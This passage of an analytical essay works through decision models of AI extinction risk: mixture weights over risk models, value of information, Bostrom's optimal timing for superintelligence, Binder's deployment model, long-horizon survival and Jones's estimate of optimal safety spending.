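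A max-min rule, which judges each action by its worst case, fails here because anyone who followed it would do nothing. In the worst of Harriet's models, doom is unavoidable, so every precaution is wasted money.

Whether r₁ is zero depends on the action. Better biosecurity might be useless against the AI in Harriet's first model, while an international halt might prevent anyone from building it. MIRI, which holds something like the first model, thinks government action could still avert extinction. If a halt lowered the chance of doom in that model from 100% to 50%, it would cut Harriet's total by 2.5 percentage points, about seven times as much as halving the risk in her second model would. So the pessimistic model can dominate the case for one policy and be irrelevant to another.

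If an action cuts the risk from every component by the same fraction, each component's share of the action's value equals its share of expected harm. The estimator could then use the 99% from her earlier calculation unadjusted. Her two classes would contribute equally to a precaution's value only if the fraction of risk it removed from known threats were 138 times as large as the fraction it removed from a species-like AI. Some measures, such as an asteroid defence, are probably that lopsided, but few measures aimed at AI would be.

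A precaution can also add risk, for example by leading to a war or stopping people from building something protective. Suppose one halves the species risk, which is worth 0.33 points to the estimator, but adds 0.1 points of risk in both classes. At a weight of 10%, it is still worth 0.23 points before counting its cost. At a weight of 3%, halving the species risk gains only 0.1 points, which is about as much as the precaution adds.

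### The chance to learn first

The weight matters again when someone can learn which component is right before choosing. In the two simple cases, suppose full precaution means a sure loss of 10% of L. Without further information, it's better to go without precaution, since the expected loss is then only 5% of L.

Now suppose an oracle will identify the right component. In the first case there is only one component, so the oracle is worthless. In the second case there is a 10% chance that it points to the dangerous component, and then the person pays 10% of L for protection. Otherwise she pays nothing and loses nothing. Her expected loss drops from 5% of L to 1%, so the oracle is worth 4% of L. This is the *value of information*, and in general it equals

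min over a of Σ wᵢ·lossᵢ(a) − Σ wᵢ · (min over a of lossᵢ(a)),

where lossᵢ(a) is the expected loss from action a in component i, including its cost. The first term is the best she can do with one action for every component. The second is what she can do if she matches the action to the component.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test identifies the right component 80% of the time. A warning then raises the risk to about 15%, which justifies buying protection, and an all-clear lowers it to about 1.4%. This test is worth 1.4% of L. If the test is only 60% accurate, a warning raises the risk to only about 7%. She would still not buy protection, so the test is worth nothing to her.

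The value of perfect information also depends on the cost of precaution. It is highest, at 4.5% of L, when precaution costs 5% of L and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If precaution cost more than half of L, she wouldn't buy it even in the dangerous component, so she would have no use for the oracle.

Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but cause a loss equal to 1% of L. That is more than the estimator's mean of 0.67%, so she shouldn't take it without learning more. Learning whether the species class is right would cut her expected loss to about 0.1% of L. This would save about 0.57% of L, or 45 million lives if she counts the eight billion people now alive. Someone who knew the risk was 0.67%, with no uncertainty about the class, would gain nothing from the same research.

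The answer is useful to her only if it arrives before the harm does. Safe years barely change the weight she gives to catastrophe, and watching what a superhuman AI does after its release would tell her too late. She needs evidence that someone can gather in advance and on which the two classes make different predictions. If getting this evidence means delaying the technology, she also has to weigh the downsides of the delay.

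### What caution costs

Delaying superintelligence has a downside even if the delay prevents no accident, because people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery and builds a series of models from that comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

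His first model has two options, launching now or never. People have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. Much of that comes from the 1,400 years. If success only added 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

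His next model allows people to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Let m₀ be today's death rate of 2.5% a year, m₁ the rate of about 0.07% after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the launch risk declines. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

| Risk that safety work removes per year | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
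| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In this model, the best wait before launch is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly, and also when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. The best wait depends only on the mean risk, provided that the risk declines at the same rate in each component. If the estimator's 0.67% were the risk at launch, it would be best to launch at once unless safety work could remove more than about 97% of the risk in a year.

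Bostrom adds that discounting the future by itself favours a later launch, while the prospect of a much better life favours an earlier one. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly until that point and then being ready for a short pause, often of months or a few years.

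One version of the model uses a mixture prior, in which the risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the mean is 50%. Researchers test the system at intervals, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If the risk stayed fixed, a single pass would lower the mean to about 20% and a single failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it doesn't, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Bostrom finds that testing helps, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

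Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause can go wrong. For example, the work could move to less careful countries or to the military, computing power could pile up and lead to a sudden jump when the pause ends, or a temporary ban could become permanent. These failures belong in the estimator's calculation as costs or as negative values of rᵢ, but they are not arguments against a pause that works.

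The biggest limitation is whose interests count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that he has set aside the impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, and other important factors. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs the risk of a launch against other threats to humanity. Suppose those threats amount to 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 5% and shrinks by a tenth each year. Humanity is most likely to survive both if it waits about 16 years to launch, when the launch risk is a little under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's formula favors launching immediately, because it uses the 2.5% a year at which individuals die instead of the 0.1% yearly risk to humanity.

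Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI, including Bostrom's, abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's calculation he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

### Long horizons

Binder's comparison depends on humanity's long-run survival, and over long periods the benign component can account for most of the average chance of survival. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a yearly extinction risk of 1% and one of 0.01%. The pessimistic component contributes 99% of the average risk in the first year. But the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, under the pessimistic component and about 90% under the benign one. The average chance of survival is 45%, and the benign component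 contributes more than 99.99% of it.

Averaging the yearly risks first would be a mistake, as it is in Ord's example of an institution's lifespan. There, averaging gives a risk of 0.505% a year and only a 0.6% chance that the institution lasts 1,000 years.

A long horizon also affects the value of precautions. If the yearly risks never change, humanity can expect to last about 100 years in the pessimistic component and 10,000 in the benign one. Removing all the risk for a single year is 100 times as likely to prevent extinction in the pessimistic component, but each extinction prevented there saves only a hundredth as many expected years. The two effects cancel, so the precaution adds exactly one expected year in either component. Someone who wants to maximise humanity's expected lifespan should then count each component in proportion to its weight, and the pessimistic one does not dominate.

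By contrast, nearly all of the benefit of a permanent cut comes from the worlds that were already fairly safe. Lowering the yearly risk by a tenth forever adds about 11 years in the pessimistic component and about 1,100 in the benign one.

The result is different if the danger from AI is temporary. Suppose humanity must get through one dangerous transition, after which the risk is equally low in both components. The future at stake is then equally long in each, so its length cancels, and the pessimistic component dominates as before. The estimator can't determine which of these descriptions is right from her 6.69%, which covers only fifty years.

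### Jones's estimate of what to spend

How much to spend also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. The economist Charles Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by comparing AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

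In his model, a typical person gives up some consumption to lower a one-time risk of extinction. If x is the amount spent, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how effective spending is. In his main case the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

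Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input evenly from a range. The initial risk ran from 0 to 2%, the fraction of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, and the share of that removable part that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%. The value of a life ran from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and the median appears to be about 6.4%, judging by an unexplained mark on his chart. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the top of the risk range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

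Jones calculated the best amount to spend in each run as if the risk and the effectiveness of spending were known, and the 8.1% is the average of those amounts. A government that has to choose before it knows either needs the single amount that does best on average across all the runs, which could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

The March 2025 draft also seems to undercount the cost of safety spending. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year as the cost. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 0.6 years' consumption if a life is valued at 180 years' consumption. If the model counted the cost of all ten years, each dollar in the main case would buy at most about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the optimal spending would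 be zero. By a rough calculation using the draft's ranges, the optimum would also be zero in about 85% of the simulations.

There is still a case for spending, though, because so much depends on how productive the first few billion dollars are. In Jones's formula, they are only slightly more productive than later ones. In a simpler calculation, he assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, which makes the first dollars very productive. He multiplies 0.01 by a 1% risk and 180 years' consumption to get 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years, this is about 0.18% a year, or some $56 billion for the United States. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could be true even if the right number is a fraction of his published estimates.

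Jones has also modelled the benefits of AI. In slides from August 2025, he summarises an earlier paper on how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for 10% annual growth. With one common measure of how much people value extra income, the limit is 33%. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich, the limit drops to 2% or lower. But if AI would also halve death rates, it rises back to about 25%, even with this lower value on extra income. The limit therefore depends less on growth than on whether AI would save lives, much as in Bostrom's model.

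In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks whether Jones's model should allow for ambiguity aversion. He writes out a max-min version, which picks the spending that does best in the worst case, but doesn't solve it. If only the initial risk is unknown, the worst case in Jones's range is 2%, and his model then gives spending of 23.2% of GDP instead of 15.8%. If the removable fraction is unknown as well, the worst case is a 2% risk that nobody can reduce, so the best choice is to spend nothing.
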